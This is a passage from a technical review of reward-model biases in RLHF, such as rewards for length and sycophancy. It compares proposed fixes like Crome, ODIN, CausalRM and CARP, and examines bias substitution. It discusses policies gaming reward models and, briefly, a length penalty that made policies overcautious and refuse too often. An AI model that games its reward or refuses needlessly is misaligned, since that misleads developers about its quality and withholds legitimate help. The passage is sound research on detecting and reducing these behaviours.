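| Lu and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | 82.88% → 91.40% | 89.73% → 80.95% | 83.09% → 84.38% |
| *Causal Rubrics*, pairwise | 85.88% → 87.27% | 77.48% → 74.70% | 81.22% → 82.54% |
| *Causal Rubrics*, Bradley-Terry | 91.17% → 94.35% | 69.30% → 73.13% | 79.14% → 83.46% |

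The average rose in every case, by 1.3 to 4.3 points, so the overall benefit seems fairly reliable for this base model. The results by category are less consistent. Lu and colleagues found the opposite of the original pattern, with reasoning up 8.5 points and safety down 8.8.

Much of that reversal comes from the ordinary models. The two RRM models in the first two rows scored similarly, at about 91% for reasoning and 81–84% for safety, while the ordinary models they were compared with differed from each other by more than 11 points in each category. Lu and colleagues changed the type of model, the handling of ties and the amount of data at once, so their experiment can't show which change mattered. With a 2-billion-parameter model, safety fell further, from 83.24% to 68.92%, and the average did not improve.

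### Changing one attribute at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* proposes Crome, which adds comparisons between on-topic replies. It has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a prompt and its replies and lists five attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and conciseness.
2. Gemini makes the preferred reply worse on one attribute at a time, and the rejected reply better on one attribute at a time. In each new pair, the better version wins.
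3. Pairs of original or rewritten replies get an unrelated prompt and a tie label.
4. An ordinary reward model filters out the pairs it already predicts well. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

In the Canberra pair, Gemini might make the padded reply less accurate by naming Sydney as the capital, or less concise by stretching it to 150 words. The padded reply beats both versions. Under a question about soup, the Canberra and Sydney versions tie. For a tie, the training loss is

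$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

The 150-word version gives the reward model a useful on-topic pair in which the longer reply loses. But Crome also keeps the annotator's label, which ranks the padded reply above "Canberra". Because "Canberra" lost, Gemini also has to improve it, and if completeness is one of the attributes, Gemini may add facts the user didn't want.

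Crome did better than RRM in most of the paper's tests. With a pairwise model based on Gemma-2-9b-it, its RewardBench accuracy was 87.84%, compared with 82.54% for RRM and 81.22% for an ordinary reward model. When the correct reply was shorter by at least 20 tokens, Crome chose it 83.1% of the time. A policy trained with DPO using Crome had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9%, compared with 56.2% using RRM and 52.4% using the ordinary model. Although Crome did much better on the fixed test of length, its policy's replies were only about 4% shorter than those of the ordinary policy.

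The paper also used reWordBench, which alters prompts and replies in ways meant to preserve which reply is better. Crome's accuracy averaged 9.1 points higher than RRM's across 23 kinds of alteration. More than half of that gain came from three tests that put jailbreak instructions (text meant to get around a model's safety training) before harmful requests. Crome scored 31 points lower than RRM on a test that appended each reply's code to the other.

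Crome only slightly reduced harmful replies under best-of-N selection. As N rose from 2 to 32, the attack success rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome.

Ties between off-topic replies leave the same gap as in RRM, so the paper's experiment with on-topic ties is especially relevant. Gemini rewrote the worse reply to match the better one's content while keeping the worse reply's own style, and the rewritten reply and the better one became a tie under the original prompt. The table shows the gain over RRM, in percentage points, when the rewritten winning and losing pairs were combined with each kind of tie.

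| Ties added | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Off-topic | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| On-topic, matched content | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Both | 4.6 | 11.3 |

The paper favors off-topic ties, which did best on RewardBench and don't require a rewrite that matches the content exactly. On reWordBench, however, off-topic ties did slightly worse than training without ties, and on-topic ties did best. This fits the argument about RRM, since only on-topic ties train the reward model to ignore style when both replies answer the question.

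### Holding content or length fixed

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) address only length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred reply was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the replies. Some rewrites keep a reply's content but change its length to match the other reply in the pair. Others keep the length but make the content worse, for example by removing details or changing facts. This produced about 945,000 new pairs.

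They then discarded the annotators' labels and used a reference reward model to look for *preference flips*. Suppose this model scores the padded Canberra reply above "Canberra". GPT-4o-mini shortens the padded reply to "Canberra, not Sydney or Melbourne". If the model now scores "Canberra" higher, the preference has flipped. If more than half of the rewrites cause a flip, the method classifies the original preference as length bias. It then trains the new reward model to prefer "Canberra" to the shortened reply, and to prefer the padded reply to an equally long version that names Sydney as the capital.

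By this test, 47% of the pairs showed length bias. But a flip shows only that the rewrite changed the reference model's preference, not which reply is better. Shortening a reply may remove a useful fact, which could make it the worse of the two. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check whether the rewrites preserved or changed the content as intended, and it rejected fewer than 1%. The researchers also assume that a preference between two replies of similar length reflects the quality of their content, although it could reflect formatting or tone.

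The last row of the table covers Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a clearly shorter reply. Training on these pairs removed most of the reward model's measured preference for length, but the model scored close to chance on the standard tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| RewardBench, safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
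| RewardBench, reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| People preferred the shorter reply | 24.9% | 49.3% |

Kim and colleagues describe the new scores as more balanced across categories, but random guessing would be just as balanced, with 50% in every category. The original model did worse than chance on the last test because it usually chose the longer reply. The new model no longer does this, but it hasn't learned why people preferred the shorter reply.

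The policy results are better. After PPO training, the length-controlled win rate against a Llama 2 chat model was 18.97% with the old reward model and 37.18% with the new one. The raw win rate rose less, from 28.45% to 32.55%, and replies were about 45% shorter. As with RRM, much of the measured gain is in concision. A reward model that does poorly on RewardBench may still be useful for comparing one policy's replies, particularly if it was trained on pairs in which one reply has worse content but the same length.

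### Who decides which attributes matter

Crome works only if the language model correctly identifies what makes an answer good. The paper tested this by replacing Gemini's lists with five fixed attributes that are often spurious, such as length and emojis, and performance fell significantly.

Even Gemini's lists of the attributes that matter can include artifacts. In the worked example in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the preferred reply opens with "Sure, here is a table". Gemini lists format as an attribute, which is reasonable because the user asked for a table. But under format, it also gives credit for an introductory sentence that acknowledges the question. Such a sentence is very close to the stock phrase that Liu and colleagues planted as an artifact. Gemini reads the replies before making its list, so it may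 include a feature only because the preferred reply has it.

When the weaker Gemma 3 27B replaced Gemini, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.4 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The paper takes the remaining lead as evidence that the causal method itself helps. Crome's reward model also scored about 3 points higher on RewardBench than Gemini did as a judge, so Crome does more than copy Gemini's verdicts. However, Gemini judged without a list of attributes, so the comparison somewhat favors Crome.

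RRM, Crome and the method of Kim and colleagues all use a rule or a model to label the added pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend asking people to judge controlled pairs instead. For example, people could compare a padded reply with a shorter version with the same content. A thousand such judgments would measure, to within about 3 percentage points, how often people favour padding. They would also show on which prompts the longer version is easier to follow, a possibility that automatic tie labels exclude.

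Human labels cost more than automatic ones. Crome's paper estimates that it costs about $120 to have Gemini rewrite 600,000 replies, which would pay for very few human judgments. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 500 rewritten pairs, so a small study is practical. Developers could use such a study to check a sample of the automatic labels before training on the rest.

New human labels, including those on controlled pairs, can correct a reward model's misattribution, but they will still reflect any real preference that labelers have for padding. Labeling a pair as a tie overrides that preference, but only because a developer has decided that it shouldn't count.

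The same difficulty arises with sycophancy. Telling annotators the right answer before they choose would stop them from picking a false reply by mistake, but it wouldn't change labels from annotators who know the answer and still prefer the reply that agrees with the user.

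## Can the reward model be built to ignore artifacts or follow intent?

Developers can build a reward model that largely ignores an artifact if they have identified it and can measure it. Two methods from 2026 try to work without identifying the artifact first. One splits the model's representation of a reply into two parts, and the other scores how well the reply fits the prompt. Both improve accuracy on standard tests, but it is less clear that they do so for the reasons their designers give.

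### Removing length alone

The earlier methods dealt only with length. *ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two output layers, or heads, which share one representation of the text. One head produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. The ordinary preference loss applies to their sum, and a second loss pulls the heads apart:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r^L, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the reply in tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation. The first term is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length, and the second is smallest when the length score has a perfect positive correlation with length. After training the reward model, developers discard the length head and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

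ODIN handles biased labels better than misattribution. Suppose annotators' choices follow $u + 0.5\ell$, where $u$ is quality, $\ell$ is length in standard deviations, and the two are unrelated. The losses are then smallest when the length head is $r^L = 0.5\ell$ and the quality head is $r^Q = u$, which is what the developer wants. Now suppose annotators care only about quality, but better replies tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.6 between $\ell$ and $u$, both in standard deviations. The two heads must still add up to $u$, and the quality head is uncorrelated with length only if $r^Q = u - 0.6\ell$. Padding a reply by one standard deviation then lowers its quality score by 0.6 points, although annotators were indifferent to padding.

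ODIN also has a loophole in principle. It calculates the correlation between reward and length over a batch of different prompts, but the preference loss only compares replies to the same prompt. A reward model could still favor longer replies to each prompt and cancel out the correlation by lowering all the scores on prompts that tend to get long replies. The policy results suggest this isn't a large problem in practice.

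To compare policies fairly, *ODIN* reports many training runs and plots each policy's win score against the average length of its replies. At a given length, policies trained with ODIN generally scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, under both PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. They also did better than policies trained with a length penalty subtracted from the reward. A larger KL penalty kept replies from getting longer but also lowered the win score.

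*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* instead takes the reward model's score for each reply and subtracts the typical score for replies of that length. It estimates this typical score by local regression. For each reply, it fits a straight line to the scores of the replies closest to it in length, with the nearest ones counting most. A reply halfway to the edge of this neighbourhood gets a weight of $(1 - 0.5^3)^3 = 0.67$. It then repeats the fit, giving less weight to replies whose scores lie far from the curve and none to those more than six times the median distance from it.

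For example, if a 300-word reply scores 2.0 and replies of that length typically score 1.5, its corrected score is 0.5. A 100-word reply that scores 1.2, where 0.4 is typical, gets 0.8, so the shorter reply now ranks higher. The correction has the same problem as ODIN, because subtracting the typical score also removes any real advantage that longer replies have.

### Matching scores across values of an artifact

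Wang and colleagues generalize the idea to any artifact that a developer can label. They want the scores to have the same distribution whatever the artifact's value, which is a necessary condition for counterfactual invariance but not a sufficient one. They measure the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]\big)^2$$

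$P$ might be the distribution of scores among short replies and $Q$ the distribution among long ones. $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of smooth functions, and the supremum is the largest difference between a function's averages under $P$ and $Q$. A *kernel*, which measures how similar two values are, lets us compute this difference without searching for the function.

MMD can detect differences that comparing averages would miss. Suppose half of the short replies score −1 and half score +1, while every long reply scores 0. Both groups average 0, but the MMD between them is about 0.35 with the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

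For an artifact such as length, Wang and colleagues sort replies into $M$ bins and add up the differences between bins. The full loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper also describes the penalty as acting on the model's representation of the text, but this loss applies it to the reward.) A similar penalty can be added to DPO, with the policy's probability ratio in place of the reward.

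The penalty has an *unconditional* version, which compares all replies, and a *conditional* version, which compares preferred replies only with other preferred replies and rejected ones only with other rejected ones. The difference matters in the sycophancy test, where "Yes, you are right." opens the preferred reply in 80% of pairs and the rejected reply in the other 20%. A perfect reward model might give every preferred reply 1 and every rejected reply 0. Replies with the phrase would then average 0.8 and the others 0.2, so the unconditional version would penalize the model even though it had made no mistakes, while the conditional penalty would be zero.

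The results fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained policies based on Llama 3 8B and sampled 50 replies to each test prompt. All 50 replies contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

This measure makes it hard to tell how much the behaviour changed. A policy that used the phrase in 97% of its replies to every prompt would produce it 50 times out of 50 on only about 22% of prompts. The 19.8% could therefore come from a policy that still uses the phrase in nearly all its replies or from one that uses it in about a fifth of them. The average rate per reply would have been more informative.

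The length experiment compared 60 policies trained with the penalty to 56 trained with an ordinary reward model. Most of those 56 had an explicit length penalty instead. At a given reply length, the policies from the first group tended to have a higher win score. With a stronger penalty, the reward model also ranked shorter replies higher among 50 replies to the same prompt, which is good evidence that the effect wasn't limited to differences between prompts.

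The test of *concept bias* used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. Wang and colleagues altered the training data so that every positive review involved a particular concept, such as food. A model could then learn to label any review that mentions food as positive. The table shows results averaged over three concepts for each dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and a bias of zero means that mentioning it doesn't affect the model's prediction.

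| Reviews | Measure | Ordinary | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Accuracy | 70.1% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Yelp | Size of bias | 13.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| IMDB | Accuracy | 73.9% | 57.6% | 88.0% |
| IMDB | Size of bias | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Amazon | Accuracy | 67.0% | 82.4% | 65.3% |
| Amazon | Size of bias | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The conditional and unconditional versions both reduced the average bias on all three datasets, but neither was reliably accurate. On IMDB, the conditional version had the smallest bias but was right only 57.6% of the time, and a model that guessed at random would have no bias. The unconditional version was far more accurate on IMDB but slightly less accurate than the ordinary model on Amazon. Wang and colleagues leave the reason for these differences to future work, so a developer would have to try both versions.

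The demographic bias experiment used 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that mention age, gender, race or similar attributes, sorted into 60 groups. The test asks for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. Some questions state the person's demographics, while others give only an age and a name. On questions with only an age and a name, the average bias coefficient fell from 0.224 with the ordinary reward model to 0.158 with the conditional penalty and 0.107 with the unconditional one. However, the conditional penalty raised the coefficient for gender on these questions from 0.181 to 0.264.

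### Splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduces CausalRM, which doesn't need a list of artifacts. It converts $h$, the list of numbers that represents a prompt and reply, into two shorter lists: a "causal" part $z^c$ with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$ with 512. Only $z^c$ affects the score. The non-causal part is meant to hold things like length and style.

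Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{c} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{nc} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

where each $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The terms work as follows:

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary preference loss, calculated from $z^c$ alone.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{c}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{nc}$ limit how much information each part carries. The model produces a probability distribution for each part, and these terms penalize its distance from a standard normal distribution.
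- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared error in reconstructing $h$ from both parts together. It keeps the model from simply discarding information.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an *adversary*, a small extra head that tries to predict the label from $z^{nc}$. The adversary learns to lower this loss, while the rest of the model learns to raise it, so that $z^{nc}$ becomes useless for predicting the label.

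These terms separate information that predicts the label from information that doesn't, so none of them distinguishes a predictive artifact from real quality. In the earlier set of 1,000 pairs where the better reply was longer 900 times, length alone predicted 74% of the labels. The adversarial term would therefore push length out of the non-causal part, and the preference loss could keep it in the causal part, $z^c$. The limit on information might remove length from $z^c$ if quality already predicted the labels well enough, but not if annotators really did favour long replies, because length would then improve the prediction.

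The CausalRM paper proves that the causal factors can be recovered under certain conditions. The data must come from several environments in which the artifacts behave differently, and the learned causal part must have the same distribution in all of them. The label must also depend only on the causal factors, so the proof doesn't cover biased labels. CausalRM's training loss has no term that compares environments, so the theorem doesn't show that training finds the right factors.

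The experiments are more encouraging. They used Alibaba's Qwen models to compare CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and two other methods, InfoRM and GoalRM. InfoRM limits the information in a single representation without splitting it, and GoalRM trains the representation to distinguish good replies from bad ones. "Familiar" test sets come from the same sources as the training data.

| Test | Ordinary | InfoRM | GoalRM | CausalRM |
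|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, familiar maths | 67.9% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Reward model, other maths | 83.0% | 82.5% | 82.2% | 85.6% |
| Reward model, familiar dialogue | 70.6% | 70.8% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Reward model, other dialogue | 59.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Policy's answers, familiar maths | 67.8% | 48.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Policy's answers, other maths | 83.1% | 49.9% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

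CausalRM's policy beat the ordinary one by more than 6 points on both sets of maths problems, but the policy from GoalRM, which makes no causal split, came within 1.5 points of CausalRM's. InfoRM's policy collapsed because it often failed to give the final answer in the required format. In dialogue, a Qwen judge preferred CausalRM's policy 54.8% of the time and the ordinary one 12.1% of the time, with the rest tied. Judges from two other developers also favoured CausalRM. These win rates are not adjusted for length, so they are weaker evidence that the policy stopped exploiting length.

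The evidence on length comes from the reward model. The researchers grouped the preferred solutions to maths problems by length and calculated the average normalized reward in each group. For CausalRM the averages were nearly constant, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard deviation was 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for Wang and colleagues' penalty, even though both methods explicitly target length.

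The ordinary reward model, InfoRM, and GoalRM tended to score long solutions lower, so in this test CausalRM removed a penalty for length rather than a preference for it. The test used only preferred solutions, which helps hold correctness steady, but longer solutions may still belong to harder problems. The test also doesn't show how padding a particular solution would change its score.

A better controlled test changed only the final answer in a solution. When a correct answer became wrong, CausalRM lowered the score 86.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. When a wrong answer became correct, it raised the score 86.6% of the time, compared with 63.7%. This is strong evidence that CausalRM's scores depend more on the final answer, but it doesn't show that they are unaffected by everything irrelevant.

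One test planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and at the start of 30% of both in the test data. On familiar dialogue, the ordinary reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, which was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained and tested on unaltered data. CausalRM's accuracy was only 1.7 points lower, at 70.6%, while ODIN reached 66.7% and Wang and colleagues' penalty reached 67.1%.

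The training loss doesn't explain this robustness. If the phrase was added independently to each reply, a model that chose the reply with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would match about 80% of the training labels. A feature that predictive should end up in $z^c$. Limiting the information in $z^c$ might have kept it out, but removing that limit lowered accuracy only to 70.1%. Removing the adversary lowered it to 67.3%, and removing the limit on $z^{nc}$ to 63.9%. CausalRM seems to resist this artifact, but probably not just because it has separated causes from correlations.

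### Scoring fit to the prompt

CARP, the method from Lu and colleagues, rests on the premise that a good reply should make it possible to guess the prompt. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" reveals the question, while a paragraph of compliments doesn't. Training the part that measures this takes three steps:

1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four replies each, three of which come from DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models.
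2. Run each reply through Llama 3 8B and a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a text with a small number of active features (192 here).
3. Train a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from those features.

The score for a reply is the decoder's squared error:

$$s(x,y) = \big\|\hat{L}\,u(y) + \hat{b} - e(x)\big\|^2$$

where $u(y)$ contains the reply's features, $e(x)$ is the prompt's embedding, and $\hat{L}$ and $\hat{b}$ are the decoder's learned parameters. A *lower* score means a better fit. Because four replies share each prompt, the decoder does best by relying on what they have in common.

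The theory behind the score assumes, as the CARP graph does, that artifacts are independent of the prompt and average out over many replies. It also assumes that artifacts rarely have a large effect, and that the features activated by the intent stand out enough that artifacts don't change which 192 features are active. Under these assumptions, the decoder approaches one that depends only on intent as the training data grows.

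That result is about the decoder's parameters. The paper's bound on the error for a new reply also contains a term proportional to the size of the artifacts' effects, and this term doesn't shrink with more data. Averaging over many replies can keep artifacts out of the decoder, but artifacts in the single reply being scored can still affect its score.

CARP then adds the score to the preference loss:

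$$-\log\sigma\Big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

If the preferred reply fits the prompt better than the rejected one, the bracketed term is negative, and the reward model needs a larger reward gap between the two replies to reach the same loss. If it fits worse, the pair has less influence on training. With a fully flexible model, $r + ks$ would fit the labels exactly as an ordinary reward $r_0$ would, so the learned reward would be $r = r_0 - ks$, the ordinary reward minus a penalty for fitting the prompt poorly.

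The reported settings suggest that real training is quite different. For the larger model, $k$ is 64,000, and Lu and colleagues switch the term off when the preferred reply's score is worse by more than 0.005. A pair at that limit has 320 points added inside the brackets. A difference of 0.0001 adds 6.4 points, and a 6.4-point lead corresponds to a 99.8% chance of winning.

If these figures are all on the same scale, the reward model learns almost nothing from pairs whose label conflicts with the score, apart from the extreme ones, and learns at close to full strength from pairs where the two agree. In that case, CARP would be closer to a way of selecting training pairs than to a penalty for poor fit. The effect would be limited to the second of two passes through the data, because the first uses the ordinary loss.

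### CARP's results

Lu and colleagues trained reward models on 70,000 pairs, starting from the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The table compares them with an ordinary reward model and a reproduction of RRM, the method that adds replies from other prompts.

| RewardBench accuracy | Ordinary | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, all pairs | 83.22% | 85.93% | 86.83% |
| 9B, average of four categories | 83.09% | 84.38% | 85.42% |
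| 2B, all pairs | 72.46% | 75.51% | 74.54% |
| 2B, average of four categories | 75.50% | 75.51% | 76.63% |

CARP beats RRM on both measures for the larger model but trails it on one for the smaller. The larger model improved mainly in reasoning, from 82.88% to 89.87%, and on difficult chat prompts, from 63.37% to 68.86%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. Lu and colleagues chose $k$ by its results on RewardBench itself, which slightly inflates the method's scores. But accuracy rose steadily as $k$ increased from 4,000 to 64,000, so the gain doesn't depend on a single value of $k$.

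The effect on selected replies was small. In Best-of-N with eight samples, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%. The raw win rate was 40.99% with both reward models, and the average reply became about 3% shorter. As with RRM, replies won equally often with fewer words, but the gain was much smaller.

Lu and colleagues also used rewrites to test the reward models directly. They had a language model lengthen a reply, shorten the longer version again, and write another long version that drifted off topic. When comparing the long and short versions, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 24.6% with ordinary training and 48.0% with CARP, where 50% would mean no preference about length. CARP therefore removed most of the preference, but the paper doesn't specify which version counts as correct, so it is unclear whether the ordinary model favoured long replies or short ones.

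In the other comparison, the ordinary model preferred the on-topic version to the off-topic one exactly half the time. CARP's model did so 64.2% of the time, but it still chose the off-topic reply in more than a third of cases. The off-topic replies drifted only mildly. In one example, an answer about why the Kardashians are famous moves on to the effects of social media on celebrities in general.

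### What the CARP score detects

The score ranked original replies above padded or flattering rewrites more often with four replies per prompt (87.7% of the time) than with a decoder trained on one reply each for 80,000 prompts (83.3%). But each rewrite came from a single pass by GPT-4o-mini, and Reber and colleagues found that a rewriting model also makes changes nobody requested, so the score may partly be detecting GPT-4o-mini's style.

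The score distinguished preferred replies from rejected ones with 48.7% accuracy. Lu and colleagues consider 50%, the chance level, ideal because, they argue, a score unrelated to the labels can't have picked up the labellers' biases.

Such a score doesn't reflect the labellers' judgments of quality either. This is clearest in the maths pairs, where the answers differ mainly in correctness and labellers' taste should matter little. The preferred answer got the higher score in 47% of those pairs. The score appears to measure whether a reply stays close to the question, which two competing answers usually do about equally well.

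A comparison within the paper supports this. With ordinary embeddings instead of the sparse features, the decoder spotted rewrites less often (74.7%) but picked the preferred reply 60.0% of the time, which is clearly better than chance for 300 pairs. The sparse features therefore made the score better at spotting rewrites and worse at identifying the replies people preferred. Lu and colleagues count both changes as improvements.

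The result also weakens their causal argument. They calculate CARP's effect on the gap between preferred and rejected replies as $k\,\mathbb{E}[s(x,y_l) - s(x,y_w)]$, which is positive only if preferred replies fit their prompts better on average. In the training data, preferred replies scored slightly better, but the two score distributions almost coincide.

None of this cancels the gain on RewardBench. A score that can't rank answers by itself might still help if it identifies pairs with unreliable labels. Replacing the score with random numbers of the same scale during training would show whether the gain comes from measuring fit to the prompt.

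The limit of 0.005 exists mainly to protect justified refusals, which tend to score as off topic. Raising the limit so high that it hardly applied reduced the smaller model's accuracy on safety from 79.05% to 65.68%. Lu and colleagues tested CARP mainly on single questions, so it is unclear how the method would handle a conversation in which the user's intent changes.

The score can also miss factual errors. In one example from Lu and colleagues, someone asks whether tacos are Mexican, and both the original reply and a gushing rewrite wrongly say that tacos are also called burritos in some places. The plainer original correctly gets the better score, 0.7713 to 0.7767, but the score doesn't reflect the error in both. Lu and colleagues leave factual accuracy to the preference labels and suggest that looking up outside information might help.

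## Does removing one artifact end the hacking or move it?

Removing one artifact from the reward can move the hacking to another, because the others are still rewarded. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this in one training experiment and prove that tests on a fixed set of replies can't rule out such a shift. Nobody yet knows how often it happens.

### How the pressure moves

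Suppose a user asks a question that the policy is unsure about. Before training, 60% of the policy's replies are long and hedged, and the other 40% are short and confident. The reward model gives one point for length and one point for confidence, so both kinds score 1 and training doesn't change the mix.

A developer then removes the point for length. The long, hedged replies now score 0 and the short, confident ones still score 1. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, training raises the share of confident replies from 40% to 83%. The correction removed the reward for length as intended, but that reward had been offsetting the reward for confidence.

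The direction of the change depends on which artifacts occur together in the policy's own replies. If the 40% of replies that were confident had also been the long ones, they would have scored two points higher than the others before the correction and one point higher after it. The optimized policy would have been confident 97% of the time with the original reward and 83% with the corrected one, so removing length from the reward would have reduced both artifacts.

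Artifacts are also partly informative, so removing the reward for length can remove some of the reward for useful detail, even if no other artifact increases.

Some training setups rescale rewards to a constant standard deviation, which can strengthen the incentive to exploit the remaining artifacts after one is removed. Suppose the reward is the sum of three uncorrelated features with equal standard deviations, and a developer removes one. The reward's standard deviation falls from $\sqrt{3}$ to $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single feature, so rescaling increases the weight on each remaining feature by about 22%.

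### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This reinforcement learning method samples several replies to each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. The reward was the score from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

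They tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives for its own TriviaQA answer. The last row shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
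| Reply length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers dropped | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In the control runs, which had no penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed about where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes in the other runs. MMLU accuracy and the rate of dropped answers didn't change reliably. With the penalty of 8, stated confidence also became a worse guide to correctness. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

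This is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that the hacking moved to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 15. A preference for confident replies doesn't explain why the policy got more trivia questions wrong. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution because another artifact increased and accuracy fell, but their definition doesn't require the increase in the artifact to have caused the drop in accuracy.

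They also didn't test whether the reward for confidence drove the increase. This is plausible, since Leng and colleagues had earlier found that reward models score a reply higher when it states higher confidence. But hedges add length, so a length penalty favours cutting them even if the reward model doesn't score confident replies higher.

The size of the penalty matters too. The penalty of 4 kept replies close to their original length, and its effect on accuracy was not statistically reliable. Lamparth and colleagues think four seeds were too few to reliably detect an effect this small. The penalty of 8 made replies clearly shorter than they had been before training. Its confidence interval for accuracy was wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, but lay below the interval of 0.53 to 0.58 for the runs without a penalty.

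The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues didn't count how often the model refused to answer. More refusals would lower its TriviaQA accuracy even if the answers it did give were just as accurate. The researchers think an increase in refusals is unlikely because the answers were graded against known correct ones, but a refusal would also be marked wrong.

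Other work suggests that the hacking can move to different behaviors. Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of length penalty to three larger models with a different reward model. The win rate still fell late in training, and the policies became overcautious and refused too often. Miao and colleagues showed this overcaution through examples and didn't measure it against a policy trained without the penalty.

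A policy also has many other artifacts it could move to. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited the same Skywork reward model and found that it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong language-model judge marked down. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. The audit doesn't show that a policy would learn to produce them.

### Length and sycophancy

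A length penalty might also favour sycophancy if agreeing takes fewer words than disagreeing. Lamparth and colleagues checked this with 14,375 replies that Cheng and colleagues had collected from eight language models. Each reply answered a Reddit post in which someone asked whether they had behaved badly, and Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault.

Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). That is about 31 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, so a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens would give the endorsing reply an advantage of about 2.5 points.

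These figures are observational, and a language model labelled the endorsements. The models also gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on each poster, which had no reliable association with reply length (the difference was 15 characters, with an interval that just included zero). The verdict and the endorsement label agreed on only 72.1% of replies, so the result depends on how sycophancy is measured.

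The GRPO experiment found no reliable increase in sycophancy, which it measured by how often the model dropped a correct answer under pressure. The model already did this 65% of the time before training, so there may have been little room for an increase. A better test would instead measure how often a policy trained with the length penalty endorses bad behaviour.

### Five ways a correction can turn out

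Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome of a correction by comparing a policy optimized against the original reward with one optimized against the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward changed and whether any untargeted artifact changed.

| True reward | Other artifacts unchanged | Another artifact changed |
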